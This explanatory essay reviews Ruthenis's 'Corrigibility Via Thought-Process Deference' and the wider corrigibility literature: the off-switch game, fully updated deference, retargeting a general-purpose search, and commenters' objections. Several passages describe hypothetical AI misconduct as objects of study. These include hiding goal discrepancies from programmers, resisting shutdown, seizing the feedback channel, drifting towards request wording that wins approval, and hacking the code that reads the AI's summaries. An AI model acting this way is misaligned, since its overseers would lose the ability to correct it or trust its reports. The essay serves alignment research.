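# Thane Ruthenis's proposal "Corrigibility Via Thought-Process Deference"

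## The problem the proposal tries to solve

"Corrigibility Via Thought-Process Deference" is an essay by Thane Ruthenis, who writes on AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend. According to the GreaterWrong archive (2022), Ruthenis posted it on 24 November 2022 on LessWrong, a discussion forum with a large AI safety readership, and on the Alignment Forum, its more technical sister site. The essay proposes giving an AI summaries of its own thinking, having it initially assume that this thinking is bad, and letting it learn otherwise only from human feedback. The "deference" in the title is the AI's deference to humans about its own thought processes. The post is short and describes a design but reports no experiments.

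### Why a capable agent would resist correction

A corrigible AI accepts correction, retraining or shutdown by its operators without resisting or manipulating them. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015), a workshop paper mostly from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives four conditions for this. The agent tolerates, and preferably helps with, attempts to alter it or turn it off. It does not deceive or manipulate its programmers. It tends to repair safety measures such as a shutdown button if they break, or at least reports the damage. And it preserves its programmers' ability to correct it when it modifies itself or builds other agents, so those agents must be corrigible too. The *Corrigibility* page on Arbital, a wiki that hosted much of MIRI's thinking, adds a condition that bears directly on Ruthenis's design, which is that the agent does not try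 to obscure its thought processes from its operators.

Ordinary software meets most of these conditions trivially, because it has no preference about being edited. The problem arises when an agent has a goal and is intelligent enough to predict how an edit would affect that goal. Arbital gives the example of an agent that collects stamps, whose operators want to change it so that it collects bottle caps. The agent evaluates this change by its current goal and judges it bad, because it would lead to fewer stamps. Shutdown is bad by the same standard. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell put it, you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead, so an agent can have a reason to avoid shutdown without fearing death.

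Understanding that its programmers made a mistake doesn't make an agent willing to be corrected. Soares and colleagues consider an agent that maximises a utility function $U$ (a numerical score over outcomes) and then learns that its programmers meant to give it a different one, $U^*$. Switching to $U^*$ scores poorly under $U$, and the agent now knows that its programmers will probably try to make the switch. This gives it a reason to hide the discrepancy, perhaps until it is too powerful for them to change.

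Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI and a co-author of that paper, has since argued, together with Nate Soares, that the conflict goes deeper than goals. In *"Intelligent" (Usually) Implies "Incorrigible"*, part of the online material for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they point out that solving hard problems is largely a matter of getting around obstacles, and a programmer's guardrail is one more obstacle. If so, training an AI to be capable would work against training it to be corrigible. These arguments concern agents that pursue goals consistently, and it is unclear how well real systems fit that description. Neth concedes in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (2025) that nothing in the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, obviously corresponds to a rule like "maximise expected utility". Ruthenis's post is about a future AI with roughly human-level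 general intelligence, which more plausibly fits the description.

The obvious patches don't work well. One is to penalise the agent for deception. Soares and colleagues object that the agent still gains from misleading its programmers, so it will look for some exotic way to influence them that the definition of "deception" doesn't cover. They think it is a mistake to build a system that runs such a search, even if people expect the search to fail. Another patch is to give the agent a fixed amount of utility for shutting down when someone presses the button. If the amount is too low, the agent has an incentive to keep the button from being pressed. If it is too high, the agent has an incentive to get the button pressed, and in the worst case will deliberately do harm to alarm its operators. In their simple model, an amount exactly in between removes both incentives, but it leaves the agent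 indifferent to the button, with no understanding of why anyone would want to press it. They say they would ideally like a system that in some sense understands that it may be flawed, but admit they have no idea how to formalise that.

### The hard problem of corrigibility

Yudkowsky named that missing thing in Arbital's *Hard problem of corrigibility*, which describes the task as building an agent that reasons internally as if from its programmers' point of view. Like its programmers, the agent should think that it is incomplete, that they may have made errors in building it, and that it would be dangerous for it to do anything large or strange without asking first.

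Ruthenis opens the post with a passage from this page, where Yudkowsky describes in the first person how the agent should think. The agent regards itself as unfinished and the people trying to finish it as a good thing. It accepts that "my design may contain errors". When it calculates that some action would be enormously valuable, it treats the result as possibly a dangerous mistake and checks it with the people outside. More oddly, it also doubts any calculation it has made of what would happen if those people corrected it.

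Yudkowsky offered the passage as an intuitive picture of how the agent should reason, and left open how to build such an agent. Ruthenis proposes to take it "as a literal design specification". On this reading, if the agent is supposed to think "maybe I'm mistaken about that" about its own calculations, its designers should build something that looks at those calculations and thinks so.

Yudkowsky is interested in the problem because it may have a simple core. Human values are complicated, but "let the outside force correct you" might be a compact principle that aliens building their own AI would also arrive at. He is wary of relying on it, though, because it is hard to see how anyone could test a trained-in version well enough to know that it would survive a jump in intelligence. He would want it as a second line of defence behind more specific measures, such as a reliable suspend button.

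The same page has a warning about the most natural way to give an AI humility, which is to make it uncertain about what it should be maximising. An agent with only this kind of uncertainty goes straight ahead with whatever scores best on average across the possibilities. If a sufficiently advanced agent is told that the answer depends on its programmers, it may take them apart to find out. Yudkowsky wants a kind of doubt that the agent can't just average over. The model in which ordinary uncertainty does work helps explain why anyone would have expected it to be enough.

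### Uncertainty as a reason to defer

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, a paper from Russell's group at Berkeley, study a robot whose aim is to maximise a human's utility without knowing exactly what that utility is. The robot has some action in mind, worth $U$ to the human. It can act at once. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can defer: announce the action and wait, leaving the human free to press the off switch. A rational human lets the action go ahead if $U$ is zero or more and stops it otherwise. Deferring therefore yields $U$ when the action is good and 0 when it is bad, and the robot's gain from deferring, compared with the better of its other two options, is

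$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}[\max(U, 0)] - \max(\mathbb{E}[U], 0).$$

This is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot assigns some probability to the action being good and some to its being bad. The human's decision gives the robot information it lacks, and a rational agent never expects to do worse by getting free information.

Neth retells Russell's example of Rob, an AI assistant deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. As far as Rob can tell, the value of the booking to her is equally likely to be anything from −40 to +60, so booking at once is worth 10 on average. If Rob asks first, there is a 60% chance that Alice says yes, and the average value in those cases is 30. In the other 40% she says no and the value is 0. Deferring is therefore worth 0.6 × 30 = 18 on average. The gain of 8 equals the expected harm that Alice's veto prevents, which is a 40% chance of a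 bad booking times an average loss of 20.

Neth then makes Rob more confident by moving the range to between −10 and +90, so that Rob is 90% sure Alice will like the hotel. Booking at once is now worth 40 and asking first is worth 40.5, so the gain from asking shrinks to half a point. If Rob knows the exact value, say 30, booking and asking are both worth 30 and the gain is zero. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues get the same result when the robot's belief is a bell curve. As the spread goes to zero, so does the incentive to defer, wherever the curve is centred.

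A gain of zero gives Rob no reason to disable the switch, but it also gives Rob no benefit to offset the risk that the human is wrong. Neth lets Alice's answer be misleading with some small probability. With Russell's original numbers, Rob does better to book without asking once that probability passes about 31%. In the confident case, the threshold is about 1.2%. Rob's tolerance for human error therefore falls as it learns, reaching zero at full knowledge.

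Hadfield-Menell and colleagues don't always consider it a defect that an AI defers only while it is unsure what it is supposed to do. Their example is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. The car knows what it is supposed to do, and nobody would want the toddler to have an off switch. That is reasonable if the car is right, but it is a problem if an AI stops deferring because it has become confident of something false.

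### Fully updated deference

Yudkowsky's argument on this point, in Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference*, begins with a case where uncertainty does its job. An AI considers three utility functions, $U_1$, $U_2$ and $U_3$, any of which might be the right one, and it believes that humans tend to act on whichever is right. It starts to pursue mostly $U_1$. Its programmers head for the shutdown button, and it concludes that $U_1$ must be wrong, which leaves even odds on the other two. It could gamble on one of them or look for a compromise, an outcome $u$ that does as well as possible on average. Or it could shut down and leave things to the humans, who would bring about $v_2$ if $U_2$ is right and $v_3$ if $U_3$ is. Shutting down beats the compromise whenever

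$$\tfrac{1}{2}U_2(u) + \tfrac{1}{2}U_3(u) < \tfrac{1}{2}U_2(v_2) + \tfrac{1}{2}U_3(v_3).$$

The inequality may hold even if the humans are much less capable than the AI, because they are aiming at one target while the AI has to compromise between two candidates. It holds more easily when there are many dissimilar candidates.

But the AI could instead avoid being shut down, study the humans until it has nothing more to learn from them, and then optimise what it has learned. By the AI's own standards this is better than shutting down, because it ends up with a specific target and keeps its superior abilities to pursue it. This is the problem of fully updated deference, in which an AI that defers only because it is uncertain stops deferring once it has learned all it can. An AI that can foresee reaching that point has a reason to protect itself even while it is still uncertain.

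None of this would matter much if the AI learned the right goal. But the programmers had to write the rule by which the AI turns observations into a goal, and they may have written it badly. Soares and colleagues describe an AI told to maximise people's inner satisfaction, with the details left for it to discover. It tries to learn whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more. Complaints might move it from one drug to the other, but they wouldn't get it to stop drugging people, because it isn't uncertain about whether to drug them. Yudkowsky also rejects the fix of making the AI believe that it can't learn the right goal by watching humans. An AI that believed this would have no reason to think that humans would serve that goal better than it would.

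Russell does not accept the argument. Scott Alexander, a blogger, published an exchange between the two sides in Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), seven weeks before Ruthenis's post. Russell replied that "keep observing" is an action, so the AI would submit it for approval unless it were certain to be harmless, and that a sensible starting belief would never rule out the true human utility function. Yudkowsky answered that an AI stops investigating when it expects no further useful evidence, which can happen well short of certainty, and that every learning rule anyone currently knows how to write would leave it far from human values at that point. Alexander did not pick a winner, but he said the two sides disagree about whether the AI could end up with a wrong model of human wishes that nobody can correct. That seems right, because the off-switch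 result assumes that the human's decision tracks the quantity the robot is maximising, and in Yudkowsky's cases it doesn't.

Ruthenis accepts that the problem is real and tries to avoid it by making the AI uncertain about its own reasoning. In all the schemes above, the AI doubts its goal but trusts its reasoning. That reasoning produces the plan to dodge shutdown, extract the missing information and then proceed, and uncertainty about goals gives the AI no reason to distrust the plan. Yudkowsky had come close to Ruthenis's idea when he asked why an AI that has updated on the evidence would still expect its own reasoning to be bad. He guessed that an answer might involve some recursive belief about one's own flawedness.

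Ruthenis's attempt at such a belief is the starting assumption that the AI's current reasoning is bad. This assumption covers the AI's thinking about its task, and about how to reduce its own doubt, how to explain itself to people and what to do with their answers. An AI built this way might still think of seizing the feedback channel to get its answers faster, but it would have to regard that idea as probably unsound, like all its others, and ask people about it first.

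## How the design works, from total doubt to routine approval

Ruthenis proposes that engineers wrap a trained AI's planning component in a layer of hand-written code that catches each plan so the AI can question it before acting. The code takes a summary of how the AI reached the plan, estimates whether the reasoning was sound, and refers doubtful cases to humans. Getting this started is the hard part, because at first every case is doubtful, including the AI's plan for consulting the humans.

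### What the design takes for granted

Ruthenis doesn't see how to produce this kind of doubt through training alone, so the engineers would have to add it to an existing AI. They would need interpretability tools, which read what a trained network computes, and model surgery, which edits the network directly. Ruthenis assumes both are fairly advanced, though not perfect.

The engineers have to intervene when the AI is at roughly the human level. They can't do it earlier, because the parts they want to modify don't exist until the AI has general intelligence. They also can't wait until it is strongly superintelligent, because by then it could hack its way through the attempt.

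Ruthenis expects this AI to contain a general-purpose search, a single algorithm that takes in a problem and returns a plan for solving it. Nearly all of the AI's long-term and most dangerous abilities would use this algorithm, so engineers could control most of what worries them by controlling its inputs and outputs.

Ruthenis also assumes that the AI already has a mechanism around its planning search that records how the search arrived at a plan, condenses the record and feeds it back. Ruthenis expects training to produce this mechanism by default, because an AI with access to its past reasoning can improve on it, and humans clearly do something similar. In *Internal Interfaces Are a High-Priority Interpretability Target* (2022), an essay posted a month later, Ruthenis adds that a planner has to understand its own past thoughts to plan over long periods. If the mechanism were missing, the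 engineers would have to grow or build one, which Ruthenis considers a major but not fatal complication.

### General-purpose search and retargeting

Ruthenis's description of the search closely follows one by John Wentworth, an alignment researcher who posts as johnswentworth. In *What's General-Purpose Search* (2022), Wentworth defines this kind of search as a process that takes a problem or goal, from a fairly broad range, and returns a plan that solves the problem or does well on the goal. He models it on people with varied jobs, such as an acquaintance who had to find housing for 13 people at two days' notice, ship books abroad by Christmas and moderate online debates. The acquaintance managed all of these tasks, though most came up only once.

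In Wentworth's example of search, someone with a full calendar plans a trip to the grocery store by first looking for a free slot, because time is the tightest constraint, and then picking a store near wherever they will be. Each step rules out a huge number of plans at once, so the search doesn't have to list every possible plan and pick the best. Planning also involves breaking a problem into smaller ones. To find a route from Los Angeles to Seattle, a program looks for routes from Los Angeles to places in between, such as Sacramento, and it can use the same search for these as for the whole trip. The definition covers only planning, and treats gathering information and carrying out the plan as separate abilities.

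Wentworth expects training to favour such a search because one method that handles many problems takes up less of a network than a separate method for each. Ruthenis added, in a comment on Wentworth's post, that the environment also creates pressure towards it, because an agent that keeps facing new situations can't rely on memorised responses.

*Value Formation* (2022), which Ruthenis posted nine days before the corrigibility proposal, describes the search's inputs more exactly. The search takes a world-model, which is the AI's internal representation of how the world works, and a problem specification, which picks out some features of the world-model and gives the values they should have. It outputs the available actions that, according to the model, would bring those features as close as possible to those values. For the shopping trip, the specification might pick out the amount of milk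 in the fridge and set it to one litre. Because the search runs only on the model, its plans get worse as the model gets less accurate.

Since the problem is an input, someone who can locate the search inside a network can change the problem without changing the search method. Wentworth calls this retargeting, and in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (2022) he proposes it as a way to align an AI outright. Engineers would find the search and the AI's internal concept of a good target, such as what the user intends, then set the search's input to that concept. In the comments, Wentworth explained that they would do this only to the "outermost call" of the search. The search must still be able to generate smaller problems and solve them, or it couldn't plan the leg to Sacramento.

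Ruthenis's design uses the same access to the search for a more modest purpose. The AI keeps working on its ordinary tasks, and the added code calls the search on a few extra problems the engineers have chosen.

### The structure around the search

The hand-written code has four functions, which it performs each time the search finishes a run:

1. It reads the summary of that run.
2. It estimates from the summary how likely it is that the AI's reasoning was valid and aligned.
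3. If the estimate is too low, it asks humans for feedback, ideally after translating the summary into something they can easily understand.
4. It changes the way the AI solves problems, based on their feedback.

Reading the summary should be easy, because the AI already produces summaries and the code only has to access them. The code hands most of the remaining work back to the search. It first gives the search the problem "how aligned is this thought process?", then how to ask humans for feedback, and then how to implement what they said. Ruthenis concedes that it may be difficult to phrase these problems in a form the search can work on. If the engineers can do that, the code could be fairly mundane.

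Having the AI judge its own reasoning sounds circular, but Ruthenis says the scheme is "less Godzilly than it sounds". The phrase refers to Wentworth's *Godzilla Strategies* (2022), which likens using one AI to keep another in check to asking Godzilla to save Japan from Mega-Godzilla. Wentworth objects that such plans can't recover from errors, because people use the second AI when they can't spot the problem themselves, so they won't notice when it misses something. He was less worried about AIs that serve as research assistants, since a human stays in the loop. Ruthenis's design is closer to this, at least in the early stages, when the search drafts the questions and the changes but humans review the drafts before they take effect.

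The engineers also add a validity prior to the AI's world-model. This is the AI's initial estimate of how likely a given piece of its own reasoning is to be sound and aligned, and the engineers set it equally low for everything. Ruthenis thinks adding it shouldn't be too complicated if the engineers can make sense of the world-model at all.

The estimate can then rise only through the feedback channel, a route to humans that the engineers specify in advance. The channel could be a text file in which the AI writes questions and reads the replies. Ruthenis hopes this restriction will avoid fully updated deference, because the AI may learn a great deal about the world and human wishes without being allowed to trust its reasoning about them any more than before.

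### The regress and two ways out of it

Suppose an operator asks the AI to cut an office's electricity bill, and the search returns a plan to turn the heating down at night. The code reads the summary, finds a very low estimate and calls the search again for a way to ask for feedback. The search returns a plan, but this plan also came from the AI's reasoning, so the AI doubts it too and needs feedback on it. Getting that feedback requires another plan, which the AI also doubts, so it never writes anything in the file.

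If the AI didn't doubt its requests for feedback, the loop would end, but the design would lose a protection it needs against the AI manipulating the people it asks. Ruthenis wants the AI to stop at the thought "should I really lie to get better feedback?", and it will do so only if it distrusts its own ideas about how to ask.

Ruthenis's main suggestion is for humans to translate the first few summaries by hand. They use interpretability tools to read the AI's plan for asking and work out whether it is a trick, a bad plan or a sound one. They then break the loop by letting the AI ask in whatever garbled way it has come up with, and they give it feedback. Once they have taught the AI how they want it to explain itself, it will send summaries they can understand without the tools.

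The drawback is that somebody has to read an AI's private notes well enough to recognise a trick in them. Ruthenis gives two reasons why this might be manageable. The reading methods can be slow and awkward, because humans need them only at the beginning. And the summaries should be easier to read than raw neural network activity, since training has already shaped them to make sense to something that reasons step by step. The second reason is plausible but not very strong, because a format that suits the AI's planner needn't suit a person. Ruthenis's *Internal Interfaces Are a High-Priority Interpretability Target* lists the planner's messages to itself as extremely valuable to decode, but possibly much harder than the other items on the list. They might not have a format of their own if the planner writes most of its thoughts straight into the world-model.

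The alternative is to hard-code the request. The engineers write a problem specification that directs the search to produce an honest, comprehensible translation of the AI's thoughts, and the code uses it whenever the AI needs to ask something. The AI doesn't plan how to ask, so it has no such plan to doubt and the regress doesn't begin. Nobody has to translate by hand either. This is retargeting in Wentworth's sense, with a very narrow target.

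To do this, the engineers have to express "honest translation" in the AI's own concepts, which requires greater mastery of its world-model than the manual method does. Ruthenis thinks this may still be easier than expressing human values or faithful obedience. Wentworth similarly guesses that, in his own proposal, "user intention" will be easier to write in an AI's internal language than "human values". Ruthenis also hopes that research on eliciting latent knowledge, or getting an AI to report honestly what it knows, will help, because a solution might include a formal account of honest translation.

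Mistakes look easier to correct with the manual method than with a hard-coded specification. If the humans misread one of the AI's early plans, they may notice when they see what it does with their answer, and the AI remains unsure of itself in the meantime. A hard-coded specification has to be right from the start, because the design exempts it from the AI's doubt. If it were slightly wrong, say by rewarding clear translations over accurate ones, the AI would have no reason to question it. Wentworth has the same worry about retargeting in general, and says he wouldn't want to try it on a superintelligence, where a slightly wrong target could be fatal. Ruthenis proposes to modify only human-level AI, where the stakes are lower.

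### Putting the feedback to use

Once the humans answer, the AI has to use their feedback, so the code has the search find a way to update on it. The search returns a plan, but the AI doubts this plan too and tries to ask about it. If it still hasn't learned how to ask, it is back in the same loop.

The humans again have to intervene manually. They read the AI's proposed policy for using feedback, comment on it and let the AI try again. When it eventually proposes a good policy, they force the AI to adopt it. With a hard-coded request, the AI could ask its question without help, but the humans would probably still have to force it to adopt the first policy. This is because, until the AI has a way of using feedback that it trusts, it has no settled way to count their approval as a reason to trust anything.

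A good policy has to change the AI's reasoning in the way the feedback specifies, but it isn't obvious what the AI can change, since it isn't smart enough to rewrite itself freely. Ruthenis has two main suggestions, one for each input of the search. The first is to change how the AI builds its problem specifications. When a human gives a command, the AI translates it into its own concepts and packages it as a problem for the search, and it could adjust this step to interpret commands more faithfully. In the electricity example, if the humans object that staff who work late would freeze, the AI might start including people's comfort whenever it turns a request about costs into a specification. The second is to change the world-model by adding or adjusting concepts. Some AIs might also have a kind of scratchpad where they could write the changes down. Ruthenis leaves the choice open because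 it depends on how the particular AI is built.

The AI therefore has to settle on a way of using feedback first. It can then use people's comments to get better at asking for feedback and translating its thoughts. It doesn't make much progress on ordinary tasks like the electricity bill until after that. Ruthenis describes this as starting with meta-meta-cognition, where the AI thinks about how to get and use feedback on its thinking, and working down to object-level thinking about the task. At each level, the AI stops consulting people once they have approved enough of what it does there. Ruthenis expects "smooth sailing" after the first stages.

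### How confidence spreads

Ruthenis wants the policy for using feedback to include a rule about similarity. Approval should make the AI more confident in thought processes similar to those on which it has already had a lot of feedback, and should not change its confidence in dissimilar ones. If approval counted only for the exact plan the humans had seen, the AI would have to ask about everything forever, because no two plans are quite the same. But if it counted for all the AI's reasoning, the AI could rewrite the company's contracts without asking once a few of its heating schedules were approved.

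The post has no formula for this, but some invented numbers illustrate how it could work. Let the AI start out 10% confident in any piece of its reasoning, as if it had a record of ten earlier attempts of which one was sound. In statistical terms this is a Beta(1, 9) prior. Let it act without asking once it reaches 90%. If $a$ is the number of approvals that count towards a plan, and the humans have rejected nothing, its confidence in that plan is

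$$\frac{1 + a}{10 + a}.$$

After the humans have approved 80 plans for adjusting the heating, the AI's confidence is 81/90, or exactly 90%, so it can adjust the heating without asking from then on. Then it thinks of a new way to save money, by renegotiating the contract with the electricity supplier. It rates this reasoning's similarity to its reasoning about the heating at only 0.1, so the 80 approvals count as 8. Its confidence is now 9/18, or 50%, so it asks the humans for approval.

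Experience with heating plans gives the AI some trust in the new plan, but most of the trust has to come from feedback on plans of the same kind. Reaching 90% confidence would take 72 approvals of contract negotiations, or 800 approvals of heating plans in total if the AI had only those to go on. For reasoning unlike anything the humans have seen, confidence would stay at 10% however many heating plans they approved.

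The AI can also go back to asking. If a rejection adds one to the bottom of the fraction and nothing to the top, one rejected heating plan lowers the fraction from 81/90 to 81/91, or about 89%. That is below the threshold, and the AI needs nine more approvals to reach it again.

How long the AI keeps asking depends on how much evidence its low starting estimate represents. With a Beta(0.1, 0.9) prior, the AI also begins at 10%, but that estimate counts for only one earlier attempt. It would then need 8 approvals to reach 90%, compared with 80 in the other version. So besides making the AI think its reasoning is bad, the engineers would have to decide how much evidence should change its mind. A strong prior means more work for the people answering, while a weak one lets the AI act alone after a handful of approvals.

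The same rule applies to the AI's translations of its thoughts. Most of the time it would check that its usual way of explaining itself was suitable, then use it without consulting anyone. If it noticed an unusually alien thought process in itself, it would be less sure of the translation and would ask how to express it. It could still ask in plain language, because it would doubt only how to translate that kind of thought, and people would have approved its way of reporting such doubts many times. This all depends on how the AI measures similarity, which the humans have to get right when they approve its policy for using feedback.

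## Objections, replies and the assumptions behind the design

### Does the design escape fully updated deference?

Ruthenis intends the AI's doubt about its own reasoning to shrink. Once people have approved enough reasoning of some kind, the AI stops asking about that kind, just as an AI unsure of its goal stops asking once it has learned the goal. So moving the doubt from goals to reasoning doesn't by itself solve the problem of fully updated deference. The proposal might still solve it by letting only the feedback channel raise the AI's confidence.

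It is less clear why a capable reasoner would keep to the restriction. Suppose the AI that manages an office's electricity bill has had 20 heating plans approved, and each time the bill fell by the amount it predicted. This would normally be good evidence that the AI reasons well about heating, but the design requires it to ignore that evidence, along with its own forecasts of what people will say. According to Arbital, a sufficiently intelligent agent that can predict how it will update behaves as if it had already updated. If so, an AI that is sure people will approve its next 60 plans has no reason to wait for their approval.

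Ruthenis doesn't explain what would keep the restriction in place. If it is a belief in the AI's world-model, the belief is false, because the bills are evidence about the plans, and an AI that is good at improving its world-model might correct it. If the hand-written code enforces the restriction instead, the AI needn't believe the code's low estimate. It could conclude that the plans are fine and that the check is an obstacle to get around. *Corrigibility Transformation*, a 2026 paper, tries to solve this kind of problem by making acceptance of changes through designated channels part of the AI's goal. Ruthenis's design doesn't give the AI such a goal.

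Ruthenis answers in *Corrigibility Via Thought-Process Deference* that the AI also doubts its plans for getting around the design, including any plan to seize the channel or ignore what people tell it. It would also doubt an argument that falling bills are enough evidence, since that reasoning is new and unapproved too.

The protection looks weaker against small manipulations than against drastic ones. Once people have approved the AI's usual way of writing requests, the AI no longer doubts that method, and it could gradually settle on wording that tends to get a yes without doing anything unfamiliar. That depends on how the engineers phrase the problem they give the search. Persuasive wording is a solution if the problem amounts to "get approval", but not if it amounts to "find out what people think of this plan once they understand it".

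Ivan Vendrov, an AI researcher, thinks fully updated deference was never a strong objection to uncertainty-based approaches. In Yudkowsky's example, the true human utility function isn't among the three that the AI considers. Vendrov treats this as a separate mistake. Without it, the AI still refuses to shut down, because it expects to do better than humans whichever of the three is right. If it is correct, shutting it down would be bad for humans by their own standard. If it is wrong, the problem is its false beliefs, which in a capable AI could undermine almost any approach to alignment. Vendrov takes seriously the worry that developers will by default select AIs more for getting things done than for having true beliefs.

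Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, replied that the mistake is hard to set aside. Since the AI's uncertainty eventually runs out, someone has to write a learning procedure that would reach the right answer given unlimited data. Many researchers consider this very difficult and want corrigibility because it might let them avoid it. He added that one could still be optimistic about uncertainty if that point is far away. Vendrov largely agreed, and said that even a good enough procedure would be valuable because it would provide more time.

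Christiano's reply seems right, and it also applies to Ruthenis's design, which needs a learning rule that reaches the right conclusions about which reasoning to trust. That rule may be easier to write than one for learning everything humans value, but if it is wrong, the result is again an AI that stops asking when it shouldn't.

The toy example from the previous section shows how this could happen. The AI asks before renegotiating the electricity contract only because it rates the similarity to its 80 approved heating plans at 0.1. If it wrongly rated the similarity at 1, all 80 approvals would count, its confidence would be 90%, and it would renegotiate the contract without asking. Nobody could object, because the plan would never appear in the feedback file.

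A longer record makes smaller errors dangerous. After 400 approved heating plans, a similarity of 0.2 is enough, because 400 × 0.2 is again 80. An error of only a tenth of the scale would then be sufficient. The engineers could limit how much approval carries over from one kind of plan to another, but they would then have to define the kinds.

### Ruthenis's own list of problems

Ruthenis raises several further problems and is more confident in some of the answers than others. One problem is that even a human-level AI may not be smart enough to come up with good policies for using feedback and explaining itself, but waiting for a smarter one makes the intervention riskier. Ruthenis accepts this trade-off. Ruthenis also lists as a background requirement that the engineers recognise when the AI reaches general intelligence and stop training just after that.

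Another problem is that the AI questions its reasoning only after a run of the search has finished. A run that takes the whole setup into account could produce a summary designed to hack whatever reads it. Ruthenis hopes that a human-level AI won't be able to do this, that it will no longer want to by the time it can, and that engineers will take "paranoid precautions" anyway. The first hope seems optimistic. Human hackers regularly break into software, so a human-level AI might be able to exploit the code that reads the summaries. It might also fool the people who read them.

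The people also have to know what a good policy looks like, both for translating thoughts and for using feedback. Ruthenis replies that these policies only have to be right for the AI's level at the time, not for a superintelligence, and that an AI aligned at that level can help to keep itself aligned as it grows. Some of the policies may also be hard to invent but easy to evaluate. That is plausible for a policy on using feedback, since people can watch what the AI does with their comments. It is less plausible for translation, because the main danger is that the AI leaves something out, and people can't detect an omission from the translation alone.

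As the AI learns, it may start to think in new concepts, and a translation policy that used to be accurate could begin to omit or distort important things. Alignment researchers call this kind of upheaval an ontological crisis. Ruthenis relies on the AI's habit of asking about unfamiliar thoughts to handle it, which reduces the problem to choosing a good measure of similarity. The AI would probably notice a sudden change but might miss a slow one, because it would be measuring similarity with the same concepts that are changing.

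Ruthenis is least hopeful about further training. Developers train neural networks by stochastic gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts a network's internal numbers to improve its performance. Ruthenis thinks more of this training might break everything. Developers might have to stop training the network as a whole and train only parts of it, or let the AI improve itself by other means. That could put them at a disadvantage, since they would give up the method that made the AI capable while their competitors kept using it.

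Ruthenis identifies two unsolved problems. The first is the regress. Having people translate the first summaries by hand would break it, but Ruthenis thinks there should be a more elegant way. The second is whom the AI should obey. If the feedback channel is a text file, the AI in practice defers to whoever can write to the file, which could include another program or a thief with the password. Ruthenis suspects that one change to the design could solve both problems, but doesn't know what it would be.

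### Two commenters' objections

The post drew five comments in two short exchanges. The longer exchange is about Ruthenis's conclusion that the proposal seems to simplify the alignment problem significantly. One commenter asked how the problem could be simpler than the alternatives when it has four demanding requirements that other approaches don't necessarily share. According to the commenter, developers must know that they will reach general intelligence before superintelligence, and they need "basically perfect interpretability". They also need the right translation to start the process and the right measure of similarity between thoughts, and mistakes in either look risky.

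Ruthenis replied that the disagreement was probably about which alternatives could work. Ruthenis thinks any approach that survives a jump in the AI's capabilities has to aim the AI at humans in some precise way, such as by directing it to translate honestly, interpret commands as people mean them, or pursue human values. Ruthenis considers training with a loss function, which scores the AI's outputs, plus broad pressures such as a preference for simplicity, too crude for this. If that is right, every serious approach needs very good interpretability, so needing it doesn't count against this one in particular. Ruthenis did concede that the similarity measure is a difficulty unique to this approach.

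The claim that the design simplifies the problem depends on a pessimistic view of the alternatives. Someone who thinks ordinary training can instil good enough behaviour has little reason to accept it. Even on the pessimistic view, the design replaces one hard problem with several that may also be hard. The commenter slightly overstates how good the interpretability tools must be, since Ruthenis assumes they are advanced but not perfect. They would still need to be very good for people to read the AI's first plans well enough to spot a trick.

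The other exchange is about the opening phase, in which the AI doubts everything it thinks. Another commenter called the post a "fun exercise" but disliked this phase, and would rather give up some corrigibility for an AI that is friendlier to begin with. When Ruthenis asked for specifics, the commenter suggested an AI that uses its whole model to reason about itself, whereas in Ruthenis's design engineers redirect some pieces of the AI to think about others. The commenter's version would doubt less of its ordinary thinking at any one time. The commenter admitted that this departs from the Yudkowsky passage Ruthenis wanted to implement, and that they might really be objecting to redirecting a search at all.

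### Is there a search to redirect?

Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher at Google DeepMind, disputed that idea when Wentworth proposed it. His example was A*, a route-finding algorithm that uses a heuristic, a quick estimate of the remaining distance, to decide which paths to explore first. Shah argued that good heuristics are specific to the goal, so changing the goal also requires changing the heuristic, and it is unclear how to do that inside a trained network. Wentworth answered that a program can generate heuristics automatically by ignoring some of the problem's constraints. In a maze, ignoring the walls gives the straight-line distance, which is useful whatever the destination.

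Shah then distinguished between two kinds of AI. In the first, the whole system is a search for ways to achieve a single goal, and Shah saw no reason for training to keep the search general when it could add shortcuts specific to that goal. In the second, the search is a subroutine, and most of the alignment work is in the part of the AI that chooses which problems to give it. Wentworth had roughly the second kind in mind and agreed that most of the alignment work is there. Shah eventually accepted that a trained AI could have this structure, but still expected real systems to rely mostly on skills tuned to their training domains, with search in a minor role.

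Shah and Wentworth also disagreed about whether an adult human's search could be redirected. Shah doubted that anyone could do this easily, even with the ability to read and edit the brain. Wentworth thought it would basically work, though the result would be quite different from a normal human, and conceded that most people spend most of their time acting on stored habits.

Ruthenis's design handles some of this better than Wentworth's does. It keeps the problem-setting part, which is where Shah said the work was, and uses human feedback to improve it. But the design is very vulnerable if the AI relies mostly on habits, because the hand-written code checks a plan only when the search has finished a run. If the office AI had a trained habit of cutting costs wherever it could, it might act on that habit without running the search, and the code would have no plan to check.

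It may also be hard to find the search. *Searching for Search*, an essay on this kind of interpretability, argues that researchers don't really know what "search" is beyond the textbook examples. A commenter on Ruthenis's *Internal Interfaces Are a High-Priority Interpretability Target*, who had spent five years reading the source code of a widely used database, doubted that a trained network would have clean parts. One of the database's central functions runs to more than 1,500 lines and refers to hundreds of variables, the result of 20 years of optimisation. Another commenter pointed out that the programmers' own notes divide the function into five phases, so even this code has some structure. However, a neural network has no such notes to help researchers find its structure.

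### Would the summaries be accurate?

The design also depends on the AI summarizing its thinking accurately. Ruthenis expects training to produce accurate summaries because they help the AI plan, but a summary can be useful without being complete. For example, an AI can improve its heating plans by recording which schedules worked, without recording why it considered them.

Language models offer some indirect evidence. In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3 70B to predict properties of its own answers to hypothetical prompts. They then trained OpenAI's GPT-4o to make the same predictions from the same facts about Llama's behaviour. Llama had an accuracy advantage of 17%, and the researchers ruled out that GPT-4o had simply seen too few examples. Llama also still predicted itself accurately after further training changed its behaviour. It seems to have had some knowledge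 of itself that wasn't in the training data. But this was knowledge of what it would answer, and Ruthenis's AI has to report how it reached a plan.

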